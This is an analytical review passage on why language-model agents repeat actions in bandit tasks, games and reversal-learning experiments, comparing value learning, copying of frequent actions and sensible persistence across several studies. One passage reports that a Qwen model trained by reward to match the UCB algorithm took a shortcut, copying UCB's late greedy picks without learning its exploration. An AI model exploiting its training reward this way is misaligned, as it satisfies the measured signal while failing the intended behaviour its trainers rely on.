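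When the prompt kept every past attempt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 17.2 to 10.4 per cent. When the program deleted the failures and kept only the successes, accuracy rose from 15.2 to 64.8 per cent. The second version also sampled its answers more randomly, but extra randomness did little for the version that kept the failures.

Monea and colleagues also varied the feedback. The table shows Llama's final accuracy on Banking77 in per cent. Accuracy started at about 15 per cent with the full record and 17 per cent with the random sample, in which each past attempt had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any given prompt.

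| Attempts kept in the prompt | Full record | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Successes and failures, marked correctly | 18.4 | 45.8 |
| Successes and failures, marks reversed | 9.8 | 28.2 |
| Successes and failures, no marks | 3.4 | 30.8 |
| Failures only | 6.0 | 21.4 |

The 18.4 per cent comes from a separate run from the one that ended at 10.4, and neither is much of an improvement.

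The marks clearly matter, since with the random sample, correct marks led to a final accuracy 15 points higher than no marks. But Llama also improved on that sample with no marks at all, from 17 to 31 per cent, so it isn't quite right to call the gains without true rewards negligible there, as Monea and colleagues do. On a similar task with 150 answers, it rose from 25 to 45 per cent with the marks reversed, although a learner that relied on its rewards should have got worse. Some of the improvement therefore came from seeing earlier messages and answers, whatever feedback went with them.

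Deleting the failures also changes what the model has to do. The program has already used the reward to choose what goes into the prompt, so the model sees only correct examples. It can learn from these by imitation, as it does from examples written by a person. Monea and colleagues similarly attribute the improvement to exploration combined with this ordinary ability. The model still has to find the correct answers itself, and it doesn't need meaningful names to find them. When the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary codes and kept only the successes, Llama's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 2 to 45 per cent, and without rewards it didn't improve.

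These results are hard to reconcile even with a value learner that learns far more from successes than from failures. If its learning rate for failures were zero, it would ignore them and do equally well with or without them in the prompt. Llama did far worse with them, so the failed answers must have affected its choices in a way the update rule doesn't include. Llama may have copied them. Monea and colleagues suggest that a model might be able to use its mistakes if it reasoned about them explicitly, which their models had no chance to do.

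Later work with stronger models is more favourable to this view. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had a model attempt the same problem many times. Each prompt contained all the model's earlier attempts, good and bad, with a numerical reward beside each. In the main version, they alternated between asking the model for something different from every earlier attempt and asking for its best answer based on the highest-scoring ones.

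One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote out its steps and scored them itself, so the rewards were only its own guesses about whether each step could still lead to 24. Within 50 attempts it solved 90 per cent of the puzzles. It solved 49 per cent when the researchers had it make independent attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any was right, and 47 per cent when it criticised its own answers in words. In ScienceWorld, a many-step text game of simple experiments that provides its own rewards, GPT-4.1 mini's final results were about 20 per cent better with this method than with the others.

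The results in competition mathematics are more mixed. Without its reasoning mode, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B improved from 23 to 47 per cent on AIME problems and from 9 to 33 per cent on the harder HMMT problems when it was shown numerical rewards. With reasoning switched on, rewards raised its AIME score from 67 to 80 per cent, while criticising its own answers in words raised it to 83. On HMMT it reached 60 per cent with rewards, the same as with another method that uses written reflections. For a model that already reasons, numerical rewards may therefore offer little that written criticism doesn't.

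To check that the rewards were responsible, Song and colleagues set them all to 0, and performance dropped. They show this only as curves, without giving numbers. The control is also imperfect, because zeros indicate that every attempt failed, which is different from giving no feedback. Asking the model for a different answer each time, with no rewards, also did much worse than the full method. In perhaps the most convincing test, the model had to reconstruct abstracts of scientific papers published after its training had ended. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while other methods levelled off. It couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so it was probably getting information about them from the rewards.

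Song and colleagues also examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads during a writing task. These components determine how much each earlier part of the prompt affects what comes next. In 29 per cent of the heads, attention to an earlier attempt was related to that attempt's reward, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Some heads attended more to successes and others to failures. The researchers didn't disable any of these heads, so unlike the Llama features, the heads may have no effect on what the model writes.

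The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why failures hurt in one and apparently not in the other. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, and in the Game of 24 it wrote out its steps. It also returned to the same puzzle, so it could avoid repeating a failed attempt. In Banking77 the next message is always new, and a failure on an earlier message rules out only one of 77 answers, and only for similar messages. Frogger is more like Banking77 in this respect.

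GPT-4.1 also did something in the Game of 24 that the simple update rule can't do. The rule assigns values only to actions already tried, but the correct answer is usually one the model hasn't yet given, so the model has to work out what the better attempts had in common and produce something new. A model that learns this way has less reason to repeat a rewarded action than a simple value learner does. Evidence that recent models learn well from rewards therefore doesn't by itself explain why o3-mini kept moving up.

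## The view that the agent copies frequent actions whatever they earned

If a prompt records twenty moves and seventeen of them are "UP", a model trained to predict text is likely to write "UP" next, whatever scores are listed beside the moves. According to the copying view, this is why an agent repeats a rewarded action, and the agent would also repeat it if it had earned nothing.

Copying would account for some results that are hard to explain if the agent learns what each action is worth. GPT-3 favoured the slot machine with more entries in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate on bank customers' messages when the prompt kept its failed answers, and o3-mini may have favoured moving up in Frogger even with rewards hidden. Copying also requires less of the model, because it can continue a pattern without working out the value of an action.

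In ordinary play, the two accounts usually predict the same choice, because agents more often choose actions that earn high rewards, and those actions then become the most frequent in their histories. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to write a history in which the most frequent action earned low rewards.

### Histories that repeat a poor action

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, wrote such histories for the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions (2B, 9B and 27B) of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models that Google released in 2024. The task was a bandit with ten buttons named after colours. Each button had a fixed average payout between 0 and 1, and every press added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the biggest possible difference between two buttons' average payouts. The prompt listed the colour and reward of every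 earlier press.

To build a history, the researchers had a random player make between 2 and 10 presses. They then repeated the last press between 0 and 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave each of the ten colours as its next action. They used five different colours as the repeated button and five starting histories for each colour, giving 25,000 readings per model. The model seems to have produced these probabilities straight after the history, without writing any reasoning first.

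The researchers classified each of the model's choices as frequent, greedy or other. For example, if blue has paid 1 on each of three presses, green has paid 0 once, and red has paid 2 once, then blue is the frequent action and red, with the best average, is the greedy one. Green and the seven untried buttons count as other. A button that is both frequent and greedy counts as greedy, so every choice in the frequent group went to a button with a lower average payout than some other button in the prompt.

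Overall, the 2B model chose the frequent action 96 per cent of the time. With 10 repetitions or fewer, it chose the frequent action 70 per cent of the time and the greedy action about 22 per cent. These figures imply that with more than 10 repetitions it chose the frequent action about 99 per cent of the time. It also became more certain of its choice as the repetitions increased. So reward can influence a small model's choices somewhat when the history is short and hardly at all when one action fills the prompt.

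The 27B model chose the frequent action only 14 per cent of the time and mostly chose the greedy action instead. More repetitions also made it less certain of its next choice, whereas copying would have made it more certain.

This is good evidence that the 2B model copies, because the design almost entirely removes the usual link between frequency and reward. Even a model that always chose the frequent action would score below 100 per cent if that action was sometimes also the greedy one, so a score of 96 per cent means that the two actions coincided in at most about 4 per cent of cases.

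Two other things still vary together with frequency. One is recency. The repeated button is always the last one in the history, so the model might be repeating its latest action rather than its most common one. But a fixed bonus for the last choice, like the one in the worked example, would be as strong after five repetitions as after a hundred. The 2B model's preference grew with the number of repetitions, which fits the choice kernel better.

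The repeated button also has the most recorded rewards. Because the rewards are so noisy, a single high one may be luck, and a cautious player might reasonably prefer a button with a hundred decent results, though not one with a hundred bad results. The description of the method doesn't give the rewards shown for the repeated presses, so it is hard to judge how often caution would have been sensible. But caution is unlikely to explain the 2B model's rate of 99 per cent, because the 27B model behaved differently when given the same kind of prompt.

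### What the models did in their own games

Schmied and colleagues also let the models play 64 games of 50 presses each and measured the share of buttons each model ever tried, which they call action coverage. They prompted the models either to reason briefly before each choice or to give only the choice.

Given ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40 per cent of them when it reasoned in writing, and the two larger models tried 65 per cent. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25 per cent, or two to three buttons. Given twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45 per cent when they reasoned. The paper plots the results for twenty buttons without reasoning but gives no number for them. A player pressing at random would try, on average, more than 99 per cent of ten buttons and about 92 per cent of twenty, but would earn less than these models did.

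Coverage stopped rising after about ten presses. To see whether the models would explore later given more time, the researchers doubled the length of the game for the 2B and 27B models, but coverage stayed flat. They conclude that the models commit too early to the best button they have found so far.

Copying could also produce a flat line without greed, because a model that copied its own earlier choices would settle on a few buttons and stay there. The 2B model probably did some of this. Better evidence about the cause comes from a variation on the game in which the program pressed every button once before the model took over. Every button then had one entry, so a model that copied the most frequent action would pick a button more or less at random and keep repeating it.

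This opening phase reduced regret at all three sizes. The first version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reported that the 27B model came close to UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of options it has rarely tried. The model must have been using the rewards to do this. It struggled in the ordinary game because it had never tried some of the better buttons.

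The names of the actions also mattered. When the researchers labelled the options with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90 per cent of the options when there were ten and 60 per cent when there were twenty. The payouts worked in the same way, so a preference for high rewards can't explain the difference. Perhaps a model that has just tried options 0, 1 and 2 tends to try 3 next. If so, continuing a pattern can produce exploration as well as repetition.

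Schmied and colleagues repeated the coverage test on two other families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Coverage levelled off in these too. With twenty options, the best Qwen model tried 35 per cent of them and the best Llama model 65 per cent. But they did not repeat the test with artificial histories, so the finding that larger models stop copying comes from comparing two Gemma models.

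### Where a copying habit could come from

In April 2025, Schmied and colleagues wrote that frequency bias "is an artifact of supervised pre-training", the stage in which a model learns to reproduce existing text. Binz and Schulz had suggested much the same cause for GPT-3's behaviour.

Schmied and colleagues support this view by pointing to a similar fault in imitation learning, called copycat bias. In imitation learning, a network learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. Experts tend to do the same thing for several steps in a row. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so a network that receives the previous action as input can predict the next one quite well without using any information about the road. When the network drives, it keeps repeating its last action.

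Pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because the 27B model was also pre-trained and mostly didn't copy. In the 2026 version, Schmied and colleagues say only that the bias in small models may come from pre-training "or insufficient model capabilities". The two causes could work together. Pre-training might give every model a tendency to copy, and a more capable model might override it by also learning to use the rewards. Further training with reinforcement learning reduced but didn't remove the bias in the 2B model, which is compatible with either cause.

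The model Centaur allows a more direct comparison, because it differs from its parent, Llama 3.1 70B, only in extra supervised training of this kind. It was trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on two slot machines. One paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these chances swapped after 50 rounds.

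The researchers first asked each model to predict the choices of a simulated value learner. Centaur did this better than an instruction-tuned version of Llama. Then they let the models play for themselves. After the swap, Centaur moved away from the first machine less clearly than Llama did, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout.

Namazova and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simple rule that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability. The rule predicts an adaptive player fairly well, because such a player changes machine only occasionally and the rule's errors occur mainly at those changes. But when the rule is used to make the choices, it cannot respond to the swap. A network trained on prediction could do well by learning something close to this rule. The evidence that Centaur learned it is mixed, because in other runs Centaur chose each machine about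 half the time, which looks more like random choice than copying.

### Removing the history from newer models

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found a related problem in five models much stronger than Gemma, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The copying seen in Gemma may therefore be relevant to current agents, and not only a weakness of small models.

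The models chose chemical and biological experiments from large sets of possibilities. In one task, each experiment combined a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature, with 1,728 possible combinations. The model picked five combinations in each of ten rounds, and before each round the prompt listed every combination tested so far with its result. The researchers compared the models' picks with those of standard statistical methods.

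The models' picks stayed close to combinations already in the prompt, a tendency Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. Reasoning models stayed closer to those combinations than any statistical method except directed evolution, which takes the best result so far and randomly changes one component. Switching reasoning on made the models stay even closer. The reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning texts, but their picks were hardly more novel when they expressed a stronger intention to explore. As in Frogger, telling the models to explore made no measurable difference.

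To test whether the history was responsible, the researchers removed it from the prompts of agents that also had a statistical tool, which learned from the results and could recommend combinations. With the history, these agents chose uncertain combinations more often than models without the tool, but less often than statistical methods designed to explore. Without it, they chose uncertain combinations about as often as Thompson sampling, a method that explores by acting on random draws from its current beliefs. Their picks also more closely matched their stated wish to explore.

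The effect on performance was mixed. Exploration should help more in tasks where the best combinations are far from the early ones. The researchers saw a trend in this direction, but seven datasets were too few to establish it.

This experiment shows that the contents of the prompt restrict what the agent tries, but not which part of the contents is responsible. Deleting the history removes both the past choices and their results, so the agent would repeat itself less whether it had been copying its choices or favoring those with the best results. Removing only the results, or assigning them to the wrong combinations, would test copying better.

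In a similar earlier test, Gupta and colleagues (2025) shuffled the results among the tested combinations, found that open-weight models performed no worse, and concluded that the models were insensitive to feedback. Akke and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the feedback but remained stuck near the same combinations, since shuffling the results leaves the list of combinations unchanged. On either interpretation, changing the results but not the list made little difference, as the copying view would predict.

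Other evidence from the biochemical tasks goes against pure copying. Akke and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning texts and estimate which components each agent currently believed to be best. These beliefs changed more in response to new results than an ideal reasoner's would, especially after the first round. An agent that only copied its earlier picks would have little reason to change its beliefs in response to results.

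The tool also makes the result harder to interpret. An agent with no history has to rely on the tool, and two of the tool's three ways of choosing combinations favour uncertain ones, so the tool may have caused some of the restored exploration. Akke and colleagues think the agent's own behaviour changed, because its picks came to match its stated intentions. But an agent that wants to explore can ask the tool for uncertain combinations, so the tool could also have produced this match.

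The agents also copied more loosely than the 2B model in the Gemma experiment, choosing variations on earlier experiments rather than repeating one exact action. An equivalent in Frogger might be an agent that rarely moves sideways because nearly all the moves in its history are up.

### Separate terms for value and repetition

A researcher can also estimate how much of a model's behaviour each cause explains by letting it play normally, without altering the prompt. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this with the softmax rule from the worked example, including the bonus b for the last action. A positive b favours repeating that action, and a negative b favours switching. Setting b = 1 multiplies the odds of repeating it by about 2.7, compared with the odds based on its value alone.

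The experiments used Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all recent open-weight models. Each model played three kinds of game with a scripted partner. In the public goods game, for example, both players receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute to a shared fund. A contribution raises the players' total earnings, but the contributor gets back less than they put in. Games lasted one to five rounds, and each model played 1,400 games of each kind under each set of instructions.

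Abels and colleagues calculate the value Q by looking ahead through the rules of the game, not from past rewards. The prompt discloses these rules and the partner's strategy. They estimate the model's preferences at the same time, such as how much weight it gives its partner's earnings. The best action can therefore change from round to round, for instance because a shared resource is running out. A model that repeats its actions anyway will have a positive b.

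The complete rule also allows for short-sighted planning and for random lapses:

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε / 11

P_full is the softmax probability based on all the remaining rounds, and P_one is the probability based on only the next outcome. Both include the bonus b. The weight ω is the share of short-sighted choices, and ε is the share of random ones, spread over the 11 possible contributions from 0 to 10. Without these terms, the fit might attribute poor planning to a preference or a habit.

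This method avoids a weakness in the learning rates that others fitted to Claude and GPT-4, where a tendency to repeat actions could be mistaken for slow learning from losses. But a positive b would not prove that the model repeats actions regardless of reward. The rule has no term for the last action's reward, so a model that repeats actions only after good rounds would also get a positive b. So would a model that consistently favors a round number such as 5, because the estimated preferences don't cover that bias. Because b applies only to the previous action, it can't distinguish a habit built up over many rounds from a repeat of the last move.

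The complete rule predicted new choices better than simpler versions did, but this alone isn't evidence of repetition. The simpler versions that Abels and colleagues describe in their methods change the planning, the lapses or the precision of choice, but keep the bonus.

### Past choices as a record of past rewards

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows that an agent may be using its rewards even when its past actions alone are enough to predict its next action. Xie created artificial players whose rules he knew, and trained networks to predict their choices with and without the rewards.

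In one task, the players chose among four options whose average payouts drifted over 200 rounds. Each player's rule combined learned values with a tendency to repeat or avoid its last choice, and Xie varied the weight of each part. The learned values represent Thorndike's law of effect, and the tendency to repeat represents his law of exercise.

In the most useful case, the tendency to repeat had no weight, so the players followed learned values alone, apart from some random choices. Xie trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B on the players' choices and rewards, and it gave their actual choices a typical probability of 68 per cent. When he trained it on the choices alone, the figure was still 62 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The players had kept choosing whatever gave high rewards, so their past choices already contained much of the information about the rewards.

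Xie then took the networks trained with rewards and replaced each player's rewards with another player's, leaving the choices unchanged. The Llama model's typical probability fell only from 68 to 56 per cent. Under the players' true rule, the same swap lowered the typical probability from 70 to 9 per cent. A researcher who had only the Llama model would have greatly underestimated how much rewards mattered to these players.

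Xie studied networks that predict someone else's choices, so his results don't show how a language-model agent makes its own. But they limit what a researcher can learn from an agent's records. If a network can predict o3-mini's next move in Frogger from its earlier moves, o3-mini might be copying those moves or following rewards that the moves reflect.

Changing the rewards in the agent's own prompt avoids the problem of a misleading predictor, because the experimenter observes the agent's own response. Deleting the rewards from an existing history is still a weak test. If a competent player produced the history, the most frequent action is probably a good one, so it is a reasonable choice when the rewards are missing. The Gemma experiment largely avoids this difficulty, because a random player made the first presses, the researchers added the repetitions, and the rewards stayed in the prompt.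 The 2B model still chose the frequent button, even though the prompt showed that another button had given better rewards.

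## The view that repeating a rewarded action is sensible, tested when rewards change

An agent that keeps pressing the button with the highest reward may simply be playing well, whereas repeatedly pressing one with a low reward is a mistake. o3-mini's moves up in Frogger may also be good play. Repetition is easiest to defend in tasks where rewards don't change. The harder test is to stop rewarding the action and see what the agent does.

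### Repetition in stable tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people on three psychology tasks, with 120 people per task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one of these tasks, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws 80 cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but have penalties that make them worse in the long run. The decks never change, so the best plan is to find a good one and stay with it. All five models scored higher than the people, and all except GPT-4o came close to two standard algorithms for such problems.

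In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees ten red and blue boxes and bets on whether a coin is hidden in a red or a blue one. People bet more when the odds were better, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent of their score whatever the odds. The strategy with the highest expected score is to always bet the maximum, which was 95 per cent, so the models' seemingly inflexible betting was close to the best strategy, and these two models scored highest.

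In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and must work out from feedback which attribute counts. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. Since the feedback is always accurate, the best strategy is to keep a rule after a correct match and drop it after an error. This is win-stay, lose-shift applied to rules instead of actions, so a player following one rule may pick a different card every time. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people, and the other four models did better.

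Those four models made more perseverative errors, which come from applying the old rule after a change, than other errors. This doesn't show that they were rigid, because a perfect player does the same. It makes one perseverative error after each change, since only an error reveals that the rule has changed. It then has two other attributes to try and picks the wrong one about half the time, so it makes roughly twice as many perseverative errors as other errors.

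*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward is lost by playing greedily in a bandit task with five machines, each giving random rewards around a fixed average. A purely greedy player tried each machine once and then always chose the one with the best average so far. The researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from 2024, in several ways. One version was trained on worked examples of the UCB algorithm, and another received a training reward whenever its choice matched UCB's. The table gives results from 64 games of 300 rounds. The last column is the share of games in which the player never chose the best machine after round 150.

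| Player | Average reward over 50 rounds | Average reward over 300 rounds | Best machine chosen (%) | Best machine abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7 | 25.0 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, no bandit training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, trained on the game's own rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, trained on UCB examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3 | 6.2 |
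| Qwen, trained by reward to match UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7 | 9.4 |

Over 50 rounds, the greedy player earned as much as UCB, even though it permanently abandoned the best machine in a quarter of its games. After 300 rounds, it was only about 3 per cent behind. It usually settles on a good machine, so it loses little on average, and most of its losses come from a minority of games.

Training made Qwen earn much more, but also made it more likely to abandon the best machine. The trained model did so in six games (the 9.4 per cent in the last row), compared with three for UCB and none for Qwen before training. The difference from UCB could therefore be luck, but the difference from the untrained model probably isn't.

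The written reasoning of the agent in the last row helps to explain its greed. UCB adds a bonus to each machine's average reward:

bonus = C × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the player has tried this machine, and C is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5. A machine tried only once has a bonus of 0.99 at round 50 and 1.19 at round 300. Because the bonus keeps growing, UCB eventually tries a neglected machine again. In 98 per cent of its replies, the trained agent used ln(N + 1) in place of ln t. With the same constant, the bonus for a machine tried only once then stays at 0.42, so the agent may never retry a good machine that gave a low reward on its first pull.

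Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward used in training. Late in a game, UCB nearly always picks the machine with the best average, so an agent can earn most of the training reward by doing the same, without learning when UCB explores. This shortcut does little harm when early results reliably indicate which machine is best. When the researchers made payouts noisier without widening the gaps between the machines' average payouts, the shortcut led to poor results.

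### An early win on equal machines

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a bandit task with two planets, X and Y, that might have gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every setting. In one version, each planet had gold 25 per cent of the time.

The models almost always chose X first. In the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after 3 per cent of their losses and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. In at least 90 per cent of games, each model chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100. That planet wasn't always X, even though the models usually started there. With somewhat more random sampling, DeepSeek chose X and Y equally often across all games. Early results therefore seem to determine which planet a model settles on, and a win on X makes it likely to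 stay there.

This repetition did not reduce how often the models won, because the planets were equally good. They won about 25 rounds per game, as any player would. But they could not have known that the planets were equal. A model that switches after 3 per cent of its losses switches only two or three times in 75 losses, although the other planet could easily be better than one that gives a reward a quarter of the time. The models were lucky that repeating their choice did no harm, so it is hard to call it sensible.

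In the other version, X paid 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent. In the least random setting, the models chose X in 95 to 98 per cent of rounds, and Gemini won 74.2 rounds per game, just short of the 75 expected from always choosing X. These scores support the view that repetition is sensible, but the design favoured the models because they tend to choose X first, and X was the better planet. Games in which Y was better would show how often they get stuck on X.

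Making the sampling more random did not lead to useful exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini switched actions after about half its losses, but it won only 50 rounds per game, and about 2 per cent of its replies were invalid.

To explain the repetition, Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted the value update and the softmax rule to the models' choices. With equal planets, the fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and the inverse temperature was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fit allowed. They conclude that the models learn slowly but follow small differences in value very strictly, so they keep choosing an option that gains a higher value early on.

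This explanation is probably incomplete. Suppose a model has chosen X long enough to value it at its true average of 0.25, while it still values Y at 0. If the fit counts a win as 1, a model following the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 5 would choose X again about 78 per cent of the time. But DeepSeek and Gemini repeated their choice after about 97 per cent of losses. Either the inverse temperature should be much higher than the fit allowed, or the models also tend to repeat choices regardless of their value. Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest adding a term for perseveration to find out which.

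### When the better option changes

When rewards don't change, an agent that correctly judges that it should repeat a rewarded action makes the same choices as an agent that can't stop repeating it. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) therefore asks researchers to show that a model's behaviour changes after the rewards change if they claim that it adapts through its prompt.

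A second study, *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a game with two planets, E and V, where every choice won or lost 100 coins. Each game had three kinds of phase. In one, E won 80 per cent of the time and V 20 per cent. In another, these chances were reversed. In the third, both planets won half the time. The prompt listed all earlier choices and outcomes, and included a warning that the better planet might change several times and that even a good choice could lose.

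A phase ended once at least 7 of the last 10 choices had gone to the better planet, or after 16 rounds if that hadn't happened. When the planets were equal, the program instead counted choices of the planet that had been worse in the previous phase. On the fixed schedule, the phases cycled from E better to both equal to V better, then back to E better. On the random schedule, the next phase was equally likely to be either of the other two kinds. Each model played 200 games of 250 rounds on each schedule.

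The table gives the averages. Perseveration is how many times in a row, from the start of a phase, the previously better planet was chosen. Regret is 60 coins for each choice of the worse planet, counted over up to 20 rounds after a change. The human results come from an earlier experiment, and the paper doesn't assign them to either schedule.

| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration | Regret after a change | Wins in 250 rounds |
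|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 812 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 460 | 117.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 403 | 126.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 317 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 459 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 369 | 131.1 |
| People | – | 0.495 | 2.9 | 354 | 137.4 |

All three models repeated a choice after more than 93 per cent of their wins. They differed from people mainly in how often they switched after a loss. People switched about half the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 between a fifth and a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek hardly ever.

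Switching less than people do isn't necessarily a mistake. Choosing the better planet still loses one round in five, so a player who leaves after every loss will often leave the better planet. On the random schedule, Gemini switched after losses less than half as often as people and stayed on the old planet more than three times as long. Yet it won almost as many rounds as people did and had less regret. This is the best evidence in the study that a model's persistence can be sensible even when rewards change.

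DeepSeek's results can't be defended in the same way. The two planets' chances of winning add up to 100 per cent in every phase, so a player who chose by tossing a coin would win 125 of the 250 rounds on average. DeepSeek won far fewer than that on the fixed schedule and somewhat fewer on the random one. GPT-5.2 also won slightly fewer than 125 on the fixed schedule.

Repeating the same choice can't fully explain DeepSeek's 84 wins either, because a player who chose the same planet in every round of the fixed schedule would win more than 100. DeepSeek must also have switched at bad times, which the fixed order makes easy for a slow player to do. The phase in which V is better lasts at most 16 rounds, and E is better in the next phase. A player who takes more than 16 rounds to give up E therefore moves to V just after E has become the better planet again.

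The comparison with people also needs care. The human data come from Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, who used the same three kinds of phase, the same rule for ending them and the same number of rounds. They paid people according to their results, and 154 completed the task. Because the study measured whether people's results stay the same over time, its final group was the 47 who returned five weeks later and passed several checks, including choosing the better planet at least 55 per cent of the time. If Wang, Ward and Zhang used this group, they compared the models with people already selected for doing fairly well. On the fixed schedule, the models' average wins imply that they chose the better planet about half the time or less, so a typical game by any of them would have failed that check.

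### Why wins rose while perseveration lengthened

All three models perseverated for longer on the random schedule, yet they had less regret and won more. Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest that the models respond to unpredictable changes by committing more firmly to a choice when they should explore more, and warn that a model can earn a good total while behaving rigidly. The warning is reasonable, but the measures may explain much of the pattern.

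On the fixed schedule, the better planet is always different from the last one that was better. On the random schedule, E can be better both before and after a phase in which the planets are equal. About a quarter of the phases that have a better planet repeat the last better one in this way. Under the paper's definition, a player who keeps choosing E in such a phase is perseverating, even though E is the right choice and adds no regret.

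So a player that behaved identically on both schedules could have longer perseveration on the random one and about a quarter less regret. Gemini's and GPT-5.2's regret fell by about a fifth. DeepSeek's fell by 43 per cent, perhaps because the random order also broke the cycle that had kept it one step behind.

The perseveration count also seems to include choices made after a phase has ended. No phase lasts longer than 16 rounds, but DeepSeek's average perseveration was about 20 choices on one schedule and 27 on the other. Some of those choices must have come after the payouts had changed again, possibly in favour of the planet DeepSeek was choosing.

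Lose-shift avoids both problems because the researchers counted only pairs of choices within one phase. On the random schedule, it was slightly lower for Gemini and GPT-5.2 and slightly higher for DeepSeek. The models may therefore have become a little more persistent when changes were unpredictable, but by much less than the perseveration figures suggest.

### How many losses outweigh five wins

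Wang, Ward and Zhang also fitted a version of the value update with one learning rate for wins and another for losses. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and both planets start at 0. After n wins in a row, the value of the chosen planet is

Q = 1 − (1 − α_win)ⁿ

and after k losses in a row following those wins, it is

(1 + Q) × (1 − α_loss)ᵏ − 1

Suppose a player has won five times on E and never tried V, so V's value is still 0. With GPT-5.2's fitted learning rates on the random schedule, 0.182 for wins and 0.112 for losses, E's value after the five wins is 1 − 0.818⁵, or 0.634. Each loss then moves that value 11.2 per cent of the way towards −1, giving 0.451, 0.288, 0.144, 0.016 and −0.098. E's value falls below V's at the fifth loss, which makes V the more likely choice under the softmax rule.

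For people, the learning rates were 0.935 for wins and 0.755 for losses. Five wins bring E's value almost to 1, and a single loss then lowers it to −0.51. DeepSeek's rates were 0.143 for wins and 0.030 for losses. Five wins bring its value for E to 0.538. After 14 losses the value is still 0.004, and it falls below zero at the fifteenth.

| Player | Rate for wins | Rate for losses | Value after five wins | Losses needed | Losses needed if V's value also changes |
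|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.935 | 0.755 | 1.000 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.766 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.182 | 0.112 | 0.634 | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.538 | 15 | 44 |

DeepSeek's figure of 15 is very uncertain, because the estimate of its learning rate for losses, 0.030, has a standard deviation of 0.022. The value would fall below zero after 9 losses if the rate were one standard deviation higher, and after 54 if it were one standard deviation lower. DeepSeek is probably the slowest of the four to give up E, but the fit is too imprecise to show how slow it is.

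A run of 15 losses would also be unusual, since even the worse planet wins one round in five. If a player with DeepSeek's fitted learning rates stayed on that planet, the occasional wins would keep its estimate of the planet's value at about 0.09 on average, although the true average is −0.6. The player would then have little reason to try a planet it valued at 0. If the learning rate for losses were one standard deviation higher, the estimate would fall below zero, so this result is uncertain too.

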